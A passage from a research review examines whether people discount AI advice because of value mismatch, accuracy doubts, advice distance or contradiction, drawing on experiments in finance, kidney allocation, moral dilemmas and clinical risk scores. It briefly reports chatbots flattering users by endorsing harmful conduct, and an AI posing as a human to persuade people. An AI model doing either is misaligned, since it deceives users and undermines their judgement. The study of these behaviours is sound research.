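The 37% figure fits poorly with the value-mismatch view. Both models had the same information, so the gap between their recommendations presumably reflects how they traded return against risk, plus some random variation. (Each portfolio was only the model's most common answer, which GPT-4 Turbo gave in 32 of 100 attempts and GPT-4o in 16.) An investor who could work out the forecast behind the advice, as in the earlier portfolio example, would have chosen the same portfolio whichever model advised them. Participants' choices instead reflected more than a third of the difference between the recommendations. However, they saw only one recommendation and nobody told them about the model's attitude to risk, so they had little chance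 of correcting for it.

Participants also did not discount the bold advice detectably more than the cautious advice. Although most people are risk averse, the cautious advice was the greater mismatch on average, because participants' own first portfolios had an average volatility of about 7.5%, which is closer to the bold recommendation than to the cautious one.

Testing for a mismatch requires a measure of each person's own attitude to risk. After the task, participants rated their risk tolerance from 0 to 10. This rating had almost no relation to how much closer they moved to the recommendation. People who reported higher risk tolerance changed their portfolios more, but the extra changes did not bring them closer to the advice.

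This result is compatible with a mismatch effect. Suppose cautious people moved 10% of the way toward the bold portfolio and 30% of the way toward the cautious one, while bold people did the opposite. Both groups would average 20%, so risk tolerance would seem not to matter even though mismatch explained all the variation. A better test would check whether the effect of risk tolerance depends on which portfolio a person saw. The researchers did not report this test, but they plan to release their data, so someone else could run it. The result would still be hard to interpret because people rated their risk tolerance after seeing the advice, which may have influenced their ratings.

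A factual mistake did predict how people responded to the recommendation. When asked to compare their first portfolio with the recommended one, 27% of participants said their own had a higher expected return and a lower risk. Only 3% were right. Those who were wrong closed about 14% of the distance to the recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else. They changed their portfolios just as much, but in other directions. This fits the accuracy view, because someone who thinks their portfolio is better on both measures has no reason to follow the machine, whatever their taste for risk. However, participants answered the question after making their decision, and some may have overstated the merits of their first portfolio to justify having kept to it.

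### Advisors that explore or exploit

Danwitz, Dvorak and colleagues (2025) measured participants' own leanings before giving any advice. Their paper, *Similarity and Consistency in Algorithm-Guided Exploration*, is about the choice between sticking with the best option found so far (exploiting) and trying a less familiar one (exploring). An earlier version of the paper, by Bao, Danwitz and colleagues (2022), describes the experiment in detail.

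The 587 UK participants included in the analysis chose among ten boxes on a screen. Each box gave a random number of points around its own fixed average, and participants had 70 picks per round to collect as many points as they could. Everyone played the first three rounds alone, which showed how often they switched between boxes. In the next three rounds, a control group continued alone, while the others saw an algorithm's recommendation before each pick.

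The algorithm gave each box a score and recommended the highest:

score = estimated average + φ × uncertainty about that average

The number φ (phi) sets how much the algorithm explores. Suppose that after many picks it estimates one box's average at 60, with an uncertainty of 2, while an untried box has an expected average of 50 and an uncertainty of 10. An exploitative algorithm with a φ of 0.4 scores the boxes 60.8 and 54 and recommends the familiar one. An exploratory algorithm with a φ of 3.3 scores them 66.6 and 83 and recommends the untried one. Bao and colleagues chose these two values of φ because both algorithms earned about 61 points per pick in 10,000 simulated rounds. A third, balanced algorithm earned 62.

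Despite the equal performance, participants' choices matched the exploitative algorithm's recommendation in 57 of 70 picks, the balanced algorithm's in 54, and the exploratory algorithm's in only 35. Matches overstate influence, because people would often have chosen the best box found so far without being advised to. But participants also rated the exploratory algorithm less helpful than the exploitative one (0.45 versus 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1).

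The researchers expected people to prefer an algorithm that resembled them but found no such preference. When the algorithm explored more than the participant, matches became rarer as the difference grew. When the participant explored more than the algorithm, a larger difference did not reduce matches. If people disliked the difference itself, matches should have become rarer in both cases.

Danwitz and colleagues suggest that people take consistency as a sign of competence. An exploitative algorithm tends to keep recommending the same box, while an exploratory one switches more often and can look as if it is guessing. In the earlier analysis, when the algorithm was more exploratory than the participant, each additional switch of difference between them was associated with 0.86 fewer matches. This fell to 0.17 when Bao and colleagues controlled for how often the algorithm changed its recommendation.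 The correction is imperfect because the algorithm's switches also count towards the measure of difference. Still, it suggests that much of the apparent reaction to a mismatch was doubt about the algorithm's ability.

Bao and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate how many points a recommendation was worth to each participant, given how that person had chosen without advice. The most exploratory participants had the highest values, and similarity again did not raise them. However, people who pick erratically may get high values partly because of how the model works, since a recommendation has to be worth more points in the model to change their behaviour.

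Unlike the pension experiment, this one held the advisors' performance constant and measured people's own leanings in advance. But all the participants wanted as many points as possible, and exploring was a way of getting them, which limits how well the experiment tests a value mismatch. The participants who switched most were also mainly choosing at random rather than deliberately searching for information, so their switching may not have reflected a preference at all.

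### ChatGPT and the financial professional

Neither of these experiments had a human advisor, so they cannot show whether people react differently to a machine. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (Merkle, 2025) makes this comparison in three experiments with 1,176 participants and real incentives. Participants received investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. They followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them. The difference was smaller when participants could watch their investments' performance along the way, which Merkle attributes to the outcomes distracting them from the quality of the advice.

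When participants could choose their advisor, most chose the professional. Merkle attributes this to people being unsure what AI can do until they see its recommendations. This is a version of the accuracy view, and it fits Musso and Kappes's earlier finding that people who preferred human financial advice still used AI advice about as much.

A difference in risk preference could have affected the result of Merkle's experiments, although they were not designed to test for one. The recommendations actually came from two sources, so the advice may have differed along with the label. Chatbots have tended to recommend safer portfolios than bankers do. If ChatGPT did so here, its advice may have suited the typical, fairly cautious participant better, and people may have followed it for that reason rather than because they thought ChatGPT was more competent.

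### Whether people prefer cautious advice

Whether advice is to take more or less risk might matter more than whether the adviser's risk preference differs from the recipient's. People may find one kind of advice easier to accept, whoever gives it. Two pieces of evidence on this question conflict.

In a master's thesis experiment, 384 people made hypothetical investment decisions and then saw advice from a human or an AI. They gave more weight to advice to lower their planned investment than to advice to raise it. They also gave human advice more weight than AI advice, but only when the advice was to invest less. This suggests that they did not see AI as the bolder advisor, because cautious advice from a bold advisor should be especially convincing. But the student had not predicted the asymmetry, and the difference between human and AI advice came from a subgroup analysis, which often produces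 patterns that later studies fail to repeat.

In two experiments with an investment game, people followed advice to take risks more readily than advice to avoid them, but only when the advice was good and came with an explanation. Participants had $1 to put into one of two investments in each of 100 rounds, and could click on a "financial advisor" to be told which to choose. The instructions did not present the advisor as a machine, so this is evidence about advice in general. The small stakes may explain part of the contrast with the thesis, since people may be less cautious with a single dollar and so have less reason to reject risky advice.

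Neither result would show a mismatch effect on its own. Most people are risk averse, so a bold advisor differs from most of the people it advises. If they discount its advice, they may be objecting to the difference or to the boldness. Risk seekers could settle this, because a risk seeker who still gives cautious advice more weight must have some reason other than a shared risk preference. But Clatterbuck and colleagues put the share of risk seekers at only 6 to 15%, so an experimenter who recruits 400 participants can expect just 24 to 60 of them.

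Whether people seem to resist a riskier advisor can also depend on whether a study measures their trust or their decisions. In a doctoral dissertation, *The Effects of Unethical AI Advice on Decision-Making and Advisor Evaluations*, Feng (2026) found that riskier advisors damaged people's trust but still led them to make riskier decisions. In the dissertation, "risk" means ethically dubious conduct at work that might get an employee into trouble, so the finding is weak evidence about attitudes to financial risk.

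### The problem of distance

Even if an experiment found that cautious people give a bold machine's advice less weight, distance would be a simpler explanation than the difference in risk preference. A bold machine's recommendation is usually further from a cautious person's first answer, and distance alone can lower the weight, as it did for Yaniv's better-informed students.

The pension experiment shows how large this effect could be. The researchers measured the distance between two portfolios by squaring the difference in each product's share, adding up the squares and taking the square root. Participants started an average of 0.52 from the recommendation and finished 0.41 from it. Those who started further away moved only slightly further towards it than those who started nearby, so they closed a smaller share of the gap. By the researchers' estimates, someone who started 0.3 away would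 close about a third of the distance, while someone who started 0.8 away would close only about a sixth. An investor whose tastes are far from the machine's could therefore appear to be discounting its advice because of its values when they are treating it like any other distant advice.

Adjusting for distance statistically, by comparing only people whose first answers were equally far from the advice, can remove part of the effect the researcher is looking for, because a difference in values is one cause of that distance. For example, a cautious investor may start far from a bold recommendation because of their caution. Without the adjustment, the researcher attributes the whole effect of distance to values, so neither estimate is right.

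An experimenter can vary only the advisor's risk preference by fixing in advance how far the advice will be from the person's initial choice. If someone first puts 20% of their savings in stocks, every advisor could recommend 35%, or every advisor could recommend 5%. Either way, the advice would be 15 points from the initial choice.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to compare advisors of known accuracy and different risk preferences while also measuring the judge's own risk preference. Baines and colleagues noted in their 2024 review that little research had examined the fit between an AI advisor and the person it advises. Some experiments come close. *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* reports nine experiments in which people chose between advisors who differed in accuracy or in how often they agreed with the participant. But the tasks were judging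 dots and dating events, which have right answers that don't depend on risk preference. In the index-fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues, one fund was better than the other in every respect, so cautious and bold investors should have wanted the same one.

Researchers have already tried most of the parts a better experiment would need. It would measure each participant's risk preference before any advice could influence the answer. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) used Holt and Laury's lottery choices for this, but only in a survey at the end. The survey also measured whether participants trusted the AI to keep their best interests in mind, which concerns its aims more than its ability.

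Participants would then get advice from programs that use the same forecasts and differ only in how much risk they accept. The experimenter would truthfully tell participants how accurate the forecasts had been. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) gave participants similar information in an image-recognition task. They were told that the AI was right 85% of the time and that it might miss some images that seem easy to people, so that one surprising mistake would not destroy their trust.

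The experimenter would also have to state each program's risk preference in terms that people understand, for example that it would take a sure $40 over a coin toss worth $50 on average. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) found that certain models treat risk consistently, and it compared their attitudes with those of human participants. A researcher could measure a real model's attitude the same way and report it instead of inventing one.

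Finally, some participants would need to receive the same recommendations from a person. Kovach and colleagues suggest either misleading participants about the source or finding human advisors whose recommendations happen to match the machine's. The second option is more honest, but human and AI judgements were only weakly related in their own data, so people who matched the machine might be unusual in other ways.

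The competing explanations predict different results when the distance is fixed at 15 points. The table shows how much weight the advice should get from a judge who has a risk aversion (γ) of 5, starts with 20% in stocks and fully accepts the program's forecast. Each program follows the standard portfolio formula, so the judge's best share in stocks is the recommended share multiplied by the program's γ and divided by the judge's γ.

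| Program's risk preference | Weight when it recommends 35% | Weight when it recommends 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Bolder than the judge (γ = 2) | −0.4 | 1.2 |
| Same as the judge (γ = 5) | 1 | 1 |
| More cautious than the judge (γ = 8) | 2.4 | 0.8 |

A difference in risk preference lowers the correct weight in two of the four mismatched cases and raises it in the other two. When a program more cautious than the judge recommends more stocks, its forecast for stocks must be very good, and the judge should put even more into them than it recommends. Real people won't respond this strongly, but if they reason about the machine's values at all, the weights in the first column should rise from top to bottom and those in the second should fall.

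The other explanations would produce different patterns. If people care only about accuracy, the weights should be the same in all three rows, since all the programs use the same forecasts. If they like advisors who resemble them, the middle row should have the highest weight in both columns. If they find cautious advice persuasive whoever gives it, the second column should be higher in every row. If they dislike machines in general, labeling the advice as a machine's should lower the weight in every cell by about the same amount.

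One more group would connect the experiment to algorithm aversion. These participants would learn how accurate the forecasts were and whether the advice came from a person or a program, but not the advisor's attitude to risk. If people assume that machines are more willing to take risks than human advisors, they should treat this program much like the one in the top row. They should give less weight to its advice to buy stocks than to the same advice from a person, and more weight to its advice to sell.

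## Whether a difference in moral values lowers the weight given to advice

Moral values have no parameter like γ that an experimenter could set to 2 or 5, so researchers build machines that differ in how closely their rankings of the options match a participant's. They then see which machine's advice the participant takes. People who disagree with a machine defer to it more often when its values are similar to theirs, but it is unclear whether the values are the reason.

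### Two ways to count influence

Narayanan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?*, gave online workers ethical dilemmas about who should receive a donated kidney. The study randomly assigned workers to get no AI recommendations, recommendations from an AI with ethical priorities similar to their own, or recommendations from an AI with dissimilar priorities. Workers were more likely to change their decision when the similar AI disagreed with them than when the dissimilar AI did. Overall, however, the dissimilar AI had a larger effect on their decisions.

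Some invented figures show how both can be true. Suppose each AI advises on 100 cases. The similar AI disagrees with the worker in 10 of them and changes the worker's mind in 4. The dissimilar AI disagrees in 50 and changes the worker's mind in 10. The similar AI wins 40% of its disagreements and the dissimilar AI only 20%, but the dissimilar AI has five times as many chances to change a decision. In general,

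overall influence = share of cases with a disagreement × share of disagreements that change the judge's mind

This gives 0.10 × 0.40 = 4% of all cases for the similar AI and 0.50 × 0.20 = 10% for the dissimilar one.

The weight of advice is closer to the success rate in disagreements than to overall influence, because researchers have to drop the trials in which the advice matches the participant's first answer. The success rate in disagreements in the kidney experiment supports the value-mismatch view. But overall influence is more relevant to a hospital that wants to know how much a machine with unusual priorities could change who gets a kidney, and on that measure the result is reversed.

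### Close calls

The success rates may also have little to do with the AI's values. An AI whose priorities nearly match the judge's will contradict the judge only on close calls, where the judge didn't feel strongly, while an AI with very different priorities will also contradict the judge on cases that seem clear.

Another invented example shows how much this could matter. In every case, patient A would gain more years of life from the kidney than patient B, but B has waited five years longer. The judge thinks B's longer wait is worth 2.5 years of life, so picks A when A would gain over 2.5 years more than B. The similar AI counts the wait as 3 years and the dissimilar AI counts it as 10. The judge has no opinion about either AI, and defers to any advisor when A's extra gain is within a year of 2.5 years.

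| | Similar AI | Dissimilar AI |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the judge when A would gain | 2.5 to 3 extra years | 2.5 to 10 extra years |
| Judge gives way when A would gain | 2.5 to 3 extra years | 2.5 to 3.5 extra years |
| Disagreements won, if cases are evenly spread | 100% | 13% |

The judge sides with the dissimilar AI in a far smaller share of their disagreements, but that AI changes twice as many decisions because the judge yields to it over a range of a full year instead of half a year. This judge reproduces both of Narayanan's results without knowing which AI has the more similar values. Distance poses the same problem in the investment experiments.

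Narayanan and colleagues attribute the effect to the similar ethical values that the AI displayed through its recommendations. They also report that the effect did not come from workers perceiving the AI as similar. The second finding would be surprising if workers had formed a view of the AI's priorities and discounted its advice accordingly, as the value-mismatch view supposes. Workers may instead have judged each recommendation on its merits and found the similar AI's recommendations easier to accept.

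### The same pattern with errors instead of values

The pattern also appears in tasks that have right answers. Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, varied whether a machine made the same mistakes as people. They first had 305 people each do one of three tasks: judging from a photograph whether someone was over 21, predicting whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years, or predicting whether a speed dater wanted to see their date again. This showed which cases people found hard.

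The researchers then built three kinds of decision aid for each task. One made its mistakes on the cases that most people got wrong, another on the cases that people found easiest, and the third at random. The three were equally accurate. In one version they were right as often as a majority vote of the first group (60 to 76% of the time, depending on the task), and in another they were right 84% of the time.

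Another 596 people used these aids in a judge-advisor experiment. They answered 25 cases with feedback, to learn how the aid behaved, and then 25 more without feedback, gaining or losing 10 cents on each prediction. Per 100 cases, advice from the aid with humanlike mistakes differed from people's first answers in about 26, and people changed 11 of those answers. Advice from the aid that failed on easy cases differed in about 57, and people changed 15. People therefore changed 43% of the answers that differed from the first aid's advice and 26% of those that differed from the second's, which is much like the invented results for kidneys.

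The aids' values played no part in these tasks, so similarity can produce the whole pattern without any moral disagreement. Participants also thought the aid with humanlike mistakes was more useful, easier to predict and about 6 percentage points more accurate than the aid that failed on easy cases. The accuracy view can therefore explain why they deferred to the humanlike aid more often. An AI that allocates kidneys much as the judge would may seem more competent for the same reason. If so, the kidney experiment was partly measuring doubts about ability.

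These doubts were somewhat reasonable, since an aid that says a middle-aged man is under 21 has made an obvious mistake and may get other things wrong. But being wary of absurd mistakes didn't make people good at spotting ordinary ones. According to the researchers' statistical model, people yielded to correct advice 47% of the time when the aid made humanlike mistakes and 36% when it failed on easy cases. For incorrect advice, the rates were 34% and 12%. Similarity therefore increased reliance on incorrect advice more than on correct advice. If values work the same way, an AI that shares a judge's blind spots will be most persuasive where the judge would benefit from a different opinion.

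### Trust in advisors with similar values

In *More Similar Values, More Trust?* (2021), Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman had 89 participants work with five artificial agents whose values resembled the participants' own to varying degrees. Participants reported more trust in the agents whose values they rated as more similar to their own. However, the same people gave both ratings, so someone who liked an agent might have rated it highly on both.

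In the first experiment of *Differences in Value Alignment Effects Between Human-AI Interaction and Interpersonal Interaction* (Li and Xu, 2025), 145 young adults in China read statements about social issues from two advisors, one conservative and one more open. Half were told that both advisors were AIs, and half that both were human. Participants said which advisor's views were closer to their own, then whose advice they would seek and adopt in dilemmas about finance, healthcare and personnel. They strongly favoured the like-minded advisor, to a similar degree whether the advisors were AIs or people.

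In the second experiment, 116 participants filled in a questionnaire about their values and then saw a chart comparing their answers with the values of two advisors, one with similar values and one with different values. This time the scenarios included both factual questions and value judgements. Participants again preferred the like-minded advisor, but for value judgements the preference was weaker among those choosing between AIs than among those choosing between people. For factual questions, the strength of the preference did not differ significantly between the two groups.

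Li and Xu found that shared values matter less for a machine than for a human, especially in a value judgement. This is hard to reconcile with explaining algorithm aversion by value mismatch. If people discount machines more than humans because they worry about machines' priorities, shared values should matter more for a machine. Li and Xu suggest that a value judgement prompts people to reflect that an AI has no genuine values. People may still expect AI to be utilitarian, as the University of Kent reports, because they can predict that a program will add up the consequences without thinking it cares about them.

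Participants' preference for an advisor who shared their values was not detectably weaker for factual questions than for value judgements, even though shared values have no obvious use when someone wants to know a fact. Participants may have thought that a like-minded advisor would be better informed or less biased. If so, the preference would partly reflect beliefs about whose facts to trust.

Li and Xu measured only what people said they would do in imagined situations, without giving them any advice. The study also drew attention to the comparison by showing participants how close each advisor was to them and asking which was closer before they chose between the two. Li and Xu discarded the data of anyone who answered that question incorrectly. People who have just been told that one of two strangers shares their values may well prefer that one, but this doesn't show that a user would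 notice the same difference between two chatbots.

Even when people trust a like-minded machine more, that trust may not change their decisions much. People rated the decision aids that made humanlike mistakes higher than the ones that failed on easy cases, but the humanlike aids changed fewer decisions because they disagreed with people less. A judge would consider a machine with exactly the same values and information an excellent advisor, but it would never change the judge's decisions. The AI advisors in the charity experiment by Maier and colleagues came close to this.

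### Moral advice from a person and from a machine

In experiments that give people actual moral advice, the content of the advice affects their choices, but the evidence on whether its source matters is mixed. Wolff, in a doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg, used nine dilemmas in which sacrificing someone could save others. Deontological advice, which holds that some acts are wrong whatever good they do, reliably led people to make more deontological choices. Utilitarian advice had little effect. Advice from AI and from humans was about equally influential. A second study, which extended the research to everyday moral decisions, replicated these findings.

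People might resist utilitarian advice because it conflicts with their values. That would be a mismatch effect, but it applies just as much to human advisors. Wolff's results also count against the idea that people correct for a machine's supposed utilitarian leaning. If they did, deontological advice should carry more weight from an AI than from a person, just as cautious advice should carry more weight when it comes from a program known to be bold. In Wolff's results, deontological advice carried about the same weight from an AI as from a person.

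In preliminary findings reported in *Following AI or Humans?*, judges overrode rule-based ethical advice more often when it came from an AI than when it came from a human, but the source made no significant difference to how often they overrode advice based on empathy. The researchers attribute this to how similar the judges felt to the advisor. If people already suspect machines of being cold, rule-based advice would confirm the suspicion, while an appeal to empathy might allay it. The research is still in progress, so it is too early to put much weight on the difference.

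### Sharing the decision or the reasons

Most of these experiments do not distinguish agreement on decisions from agreement on values, although two people can want the same thing for different reasons, or share a value and disagree about what it requires. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* separates the two.

The 121 participants, from the US and the UK, completed a 21-item questionnaire about their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas that each set one value against another. In one, the narrator is exhausted and behind on a presentation for Monday, but a close friend's 30th birthday party is coming up. If a participant put caring for friends above personal success, the researchers treated going to the party as the decision their values favoured.

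Three AI advisors replied to every dilemma, and participants chose the one they would want to ask about a similar decision. The table shows what each advisor would tell this participant about the party and how often participants chose that kind of advisor across all eight dilemmas.

| What the advisor shares with the participant | Advice about the party | Reason it gives | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
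| Decision and reasons | Go | Maya needs her friend beside her | 31% |
| Decision only | Go | Turning up shows discipline and reliability | 29% |
| Reasons only | Stay home | Someone so worn out couldn't be warm or present | 40% |

People seem to want an advisor that shares their values and tells them something they hadn't thought of. The researchers offer this as one possible explanation, and it would count against the idea that people dislike being contradicted. But the comparisons behind it are weaker than the 40% figure makes them seem.

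Two of the advisors recommended going to the party and differed only in their reasons. Participants chose them about equally often, so sharing the participant's reasons made no detectable difference when the decision was the same. This may be partly because the reasons were hard to tell apart. A separate group compared pairs of replies that recommended the same thing for different reasons, and their average rating was 3 on a scale from 1 (same reason) to 5 (clearly different reasons).

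The most popular advisor differed from the others in its decision. The researchers had also written a fourth reply to each dilemma, which in this case would tell the participant to stay home for the sake of their career, but they didn't offer it as a choice. Without it, nobody can tell whether participants wanted the opposite decision justified by their own values or just the opposite decision.

Participants may not have seen the recommended decision as the opposite of their own. The researchers inferred from the questionnaire which decision each participant's values favoured, and never asked what the participant would do. On the questionnaire, 88% of participants put concern for others above success and power. In the four dilemmas that set these against each other, the advisor that shared only their reasons therefore usually gave a considerate reason but recommended the self-interested choice: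 taking the better-paid job at a company with questionable ethics, writing the article that could help their career, charging a friend for a charity performance, or skipping the party. Participants preferred this advisor more strongly in these dilemmas than in the other four. Some may have wanted the better-paid job all along, and chosen the advisor that agreed with them and gave them an unselfish reason to take it.

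Participants' own explanations are at least consistent with this reading. After the eight dilemmas, they named their overall favourite advisor and said why. Of the 95 explanations the researchers analysed, 31 mentioned that the advisor matched the participant's own views. Ten of these were about the advisor that shared only the participant's reasons, 12 about the one that shared only the decision, and 9 about the one that shared both. People seem able to see an advisor as like-minded whether it shares their reasons, their decision or both.

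### From asking an advisor to letting it act

In that first part, participants had to choose one of the three advisors, so the 40% does not measure whether they wanted advice from any of them. In the next part, they could refuse all three. For each of six tasks, such as apologising to a friend, dividing $1,000 among charities and deciding which job applicants should advance, they said which advisor, if any, they would consult and which, if any, they would let act for them. They also decided whether to let an advisor draft replies to five friends who had asked them for advice.

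Participants refused every advisor in 12% of choices about consulting, 27% about drafting and 38% about acting. Consulting and acting are the most informative comparison because both questions concerned the same six tasks. The advisor that shared only the participant's reasons also lost its lead in this part, but no other advisor clearly took the lead.

Refusals were more common among people with strong priorities. The researchers divided participants into three groups by how far apart they had rated the competing values. The group with the weakest priorities refused in 5% of choices about consulting and 16% of choices about drafting, compared with 17% and 41% in the group with the strongest. There was no clear relationship for letting an advisor act. The analysis was exploratory, but the pattern is what one would expect on the value-mismatch view, because someone who cares a great deal about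 one value has more to lose from an advisor that might neglect it.

The refusals are also harder to explain by a mismatch in values because one of the three advisors had matched the participant's measured values, in both decision and reasons, in all eight dilemmas. Participants could have picked that advisor, but in more than a third of choices about acting they still preferred to have none. They may not have noticed that its answers matched their values, or may have doubted that this would continue, since they chose without seeing what any advisor would say about the new task. They may also have felt that an apology should come from the person who owes it, whatever the advisor's values. All the tasks were hypothetical, so participants who refused did not lose time that a real assistant might have saved them.

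### Different values or plain contradiction

A machine whose values differ from a person's contradicts that person more often, so people might be reacting to the contradiction rather than the values. The evidence for this explanation is inconsistent.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* suggests that people like agreement. According to Stanford (2026), where the research took place, chatbots often endorsed users' conduct in personal conflicts, even when the users described something harmful or illegal. Such advice left people surer of their own side of the quarrel and reduced their empathy, yet they liked the flattering chatbot better. The participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* seemed more open to another view, possibly because reading that a fictional pianist should play for free is less gratifying than being told you behaved well in a quarrel with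 your own partner.

But people who prefer agreement don't necessarily resist a machine that argues with them. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants talked with an AI instructed to change their minds. It presented itself either as an AI or as a person. Participants who thought they were talking to a person argued back, while those who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less openly, used words such as "but" and "however" less often, gave fewer reasons for their own position, and were more persuaded.

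Tomaino explains that people like to change someone's mind but think an AI's mind cannot be changed, so they don't bother to argue with it. Arguing strengthens people's beliefs by making them think of more reasons for them. This fits Yaniv's account, in which people discount advice in general because they know their own reasons better than the advisor's, since someone who doesn't argue has fewer of their own reasons in mind. When the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, or asked them to try to persuade their partner, participants argued more and the AI's advantage shrank.

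The AI also lost its advantage when participants received a message they couldn't answer. Most experiments on moral advice likewise show a recommendation on a screen and allow no reply. They may therefore miss one way people respond differently to being contradicted by a machine than by a person. Real chatbots, which allow replies, may be more persuasive than the machine advice in these experiments.

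IESEG's *Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?* summarises three experiments in which people whose expectations had been met tended to reject contradictory suggestions from an AI, often assuming it was malfunctioning. People whose expectations had not been met stopped trying to solve the original problem on their own.

People could then mistake a difference in values for an ordinary error, as the physicians advised by a hostile AI may have done. A judge who would give the kidney to the patient with the most years to gain might see the program choose someone older who has waited longer, and conclude that it misread the file. On a questionnaire, the judge would report less confidence in the program's ability, even though the disagreement was about fairness.

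An experiment could separate these reactions by keeping the contradiction the same and changing only what people know about the machine's values. Participants would first see how an AI had decided 20 earlier kidney cases. For half the participants, its decisions would mostly match their own earlier choices, and for the other half they would mostly differ. Everyone would then get the same new cases, and the AI would contradict them on the same ones. Participants would know that the AI's medical forecasts were equally good in both groups. If people only mind being contradicted, both groups should switch to the AI's choice equally often. If they mind the difference in values, the group whose choices mostly differed from the AI's should switch less often. That group might also become less sure of their decisions when the AI agrees with them, which neither a dislike of contradiction nor doubt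 about the medical facts would explain.

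## Whether disclosing or adjusting the machine's aims changes reliance

People could learn something about an AI's values from its decisions in 20 earlier kidney cases. A count of how often its survival forecasts came true would tell them only about its accuracy. Disclosing either is commonly called transparency, as is explaining how a system works or stating whose interest it serves. The explanations for discounting differ on which of these disclosures should matter.

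| What people learn | Example | Who should respond to it |
|---|---|---|
| How accurate the system is | Its forecasts were right 76% of the time | People who doubt its accuracy |
| How it works | It counts age and weight loss, but not family history | People who doubt its accuracy, or who must defend the decision to someone else |
| What it is trying to achieve | It accepts more risk than most investors would | People who suspect that its priorities differ from theirs |
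| Whose interest it serves | The bank that runs it earns a commission | People who suspect that it favours someone else |

Disclosing or adjusting a program's aims should not affect how much someone relies on it if they simply dislike taking advice from software. A disclosure can also work without raising reliance, since learning that a program favors risk is a good reason to give less weight to its advice to buy shares.

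### Telling family doctors how accurate a risk score is

In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022) gave 157 family doctors in the UK descriptions of 20 hypothetical patients whose symptoms might mean bowel cancer. For each patient, the doctors estimated how many out of 100 similar people would have the disease. They then saw the estimate from QCancer, a risk calculator already built into some British surgeries' software, and answered again. Doctors who wanted to keep their first answer had to retype it, so that nobody kept it just to save effort.

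The doctors gave the calculator an average weight of 0.54, one of the highest in the literature. They started an average of 16.5 percentage points away from its estimate and moved about 10 points towards it. But only 12% of the individual weights fell between 0.4 and 0.6. The doctors ignored the advice in 29% of responses and adopted it completely in 27%.

Half the doctors first read that the calculator's developers had built it from the records of 2.5 million patients, and that in a separate test it gave people with cancer a higher score than people without it about 90% of the time. Most of these doctors found the calculator understandable and trustworthy. But after adjusting for distance, those who read the description moved only 0.4 points further towards the advice than the others, and the true difference could plausibly be anything from 1.2 points less to 1.9 points more.

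An accuracy theorist could reply that these doctors had few doubts to remove. Most already thought well of cancer calculators, and they had volunteered for a study they knew was about algorithms. The 90% figure was also little help in deciding how far to adjust their estimates, because it measures how well the calculator ranks patients, and a calculator that halved everyone's true risk would rank them equally well. But participants in Kovach and colleagues' experiment, who judged ages from photographs, did learn how often their AI was right, and they also hardly changed how they used it. People seem to react more strongly to watching a machine fail than to reading a statistic about its failures.

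The doctors may have given the calculator's estimate a high average weight partly because it gave only a probability and left the referral decision to them. A cautious doctor and a bold one can accept the same 4% risk and still disagree about whether to refer the patient, so a difference in values gave them no reason to reject the number. Pálfi and colleagues did not test this explanation, which would have required giving some doctors a referral recommendation instead of a probability.

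### Showing people how the machine works

MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?* describes a field experiment at Tapestry, a New York group of fashion brands, whose product allocators decide how many of each item to send to each shop. Some allocators received recommendations from a model they could understand, and others from a machine-learning model they could not. They followed the recommendations more readily when they could not understand the model. This is the opposite of what we would expect if, as Yaniv argues, people discount advice because they cannot see the advisor's reasons.

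The researchers, who included MIT Sloan's Kate Kellogg, found two reasons why allocators relied more on the opaque model. Allocators who could inspect the simpler model looked for faults in it and sometimes overruled it. They also trusted the opaque model partly because they knew their peers had developed and tested it. The result may therefore reflect colleagues' endorsement as much as the drawbacks of an open model.

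Allocators may have been right to overrule the simpler model. An allocator who knows that a shop is about to close for repairs, and can see that the model doesn't account for the closure, should change the order. With the opaque model, the same allocator might assume that the closure was already included.

People can also read an explanation without using it to check anything. The participants in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) welcomed explanations of an AI's advice about shift plans, but the explanations did not change how much of the advice they accepted. Eye tracking showed that they spent more time looking at the explanation and less at the plan itself, so reading the explanation had apparently replaced some of their own checking.

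Some people choose not to see an AI's explanation. Harvard describes an experiment in which participants acted as loan officers and decided which of two unemployed borrowers should get a real $10,000 loan. About 80% chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation when they had the option.

### Describing a writing assistant's values

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of directly describing a machine's values. The 149 participants, about half from India and half from the US, each wrote two short texts on subjects such as a favourite food or a request for leave. As they typed, GPT-4o suggested up to ten words at a time.

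Three of the four groups saw a bar chart of the AI's supposed values. The chart showed GPT-4o's answers to 15 World Values Survey questions, including how it ranked family, work and religion. One group saw only the chart, another answered the same questions before seeing it, and a third saw the AI's answers next to their own. The fourth group saw no chart.

Without a chart, 36% of the finished text came from the AI. The charts reduced that share by a fifth on average, but only the group that saw the chart alone, at 24%, differed significantly from the group without one. That difference may not be due to the chart alone, because the group without a chart answered the values questions before writing, while the chart-only group answered them afterwards. The test also treated each person's two texts as independent, which exaggerates its precision.

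People who saw the AI's values beside their own did not rely on it significantly less than people who saw only the AI's values. On the value-mismatch view, the side-by-side comparison should have had the strongest effect. Gao and colleagues suggest that the comparison may have made the AI seem more like a person, or reduced participants' values to something too simple to take seriously.

An exploratory analysis fits the view better. Among people who saw a chart, those whose answers differed more from the AI's took less text from it, especially if they differed on social questions. However, the analysis adjusted for people's knowledge of AI but apparently not for their country. Indian participants took 44% of their text from the AI, compared with 18% for Americans. If the two groups also differed in how closely their answers matched GPT-4o's, country could explain some of the pattern.

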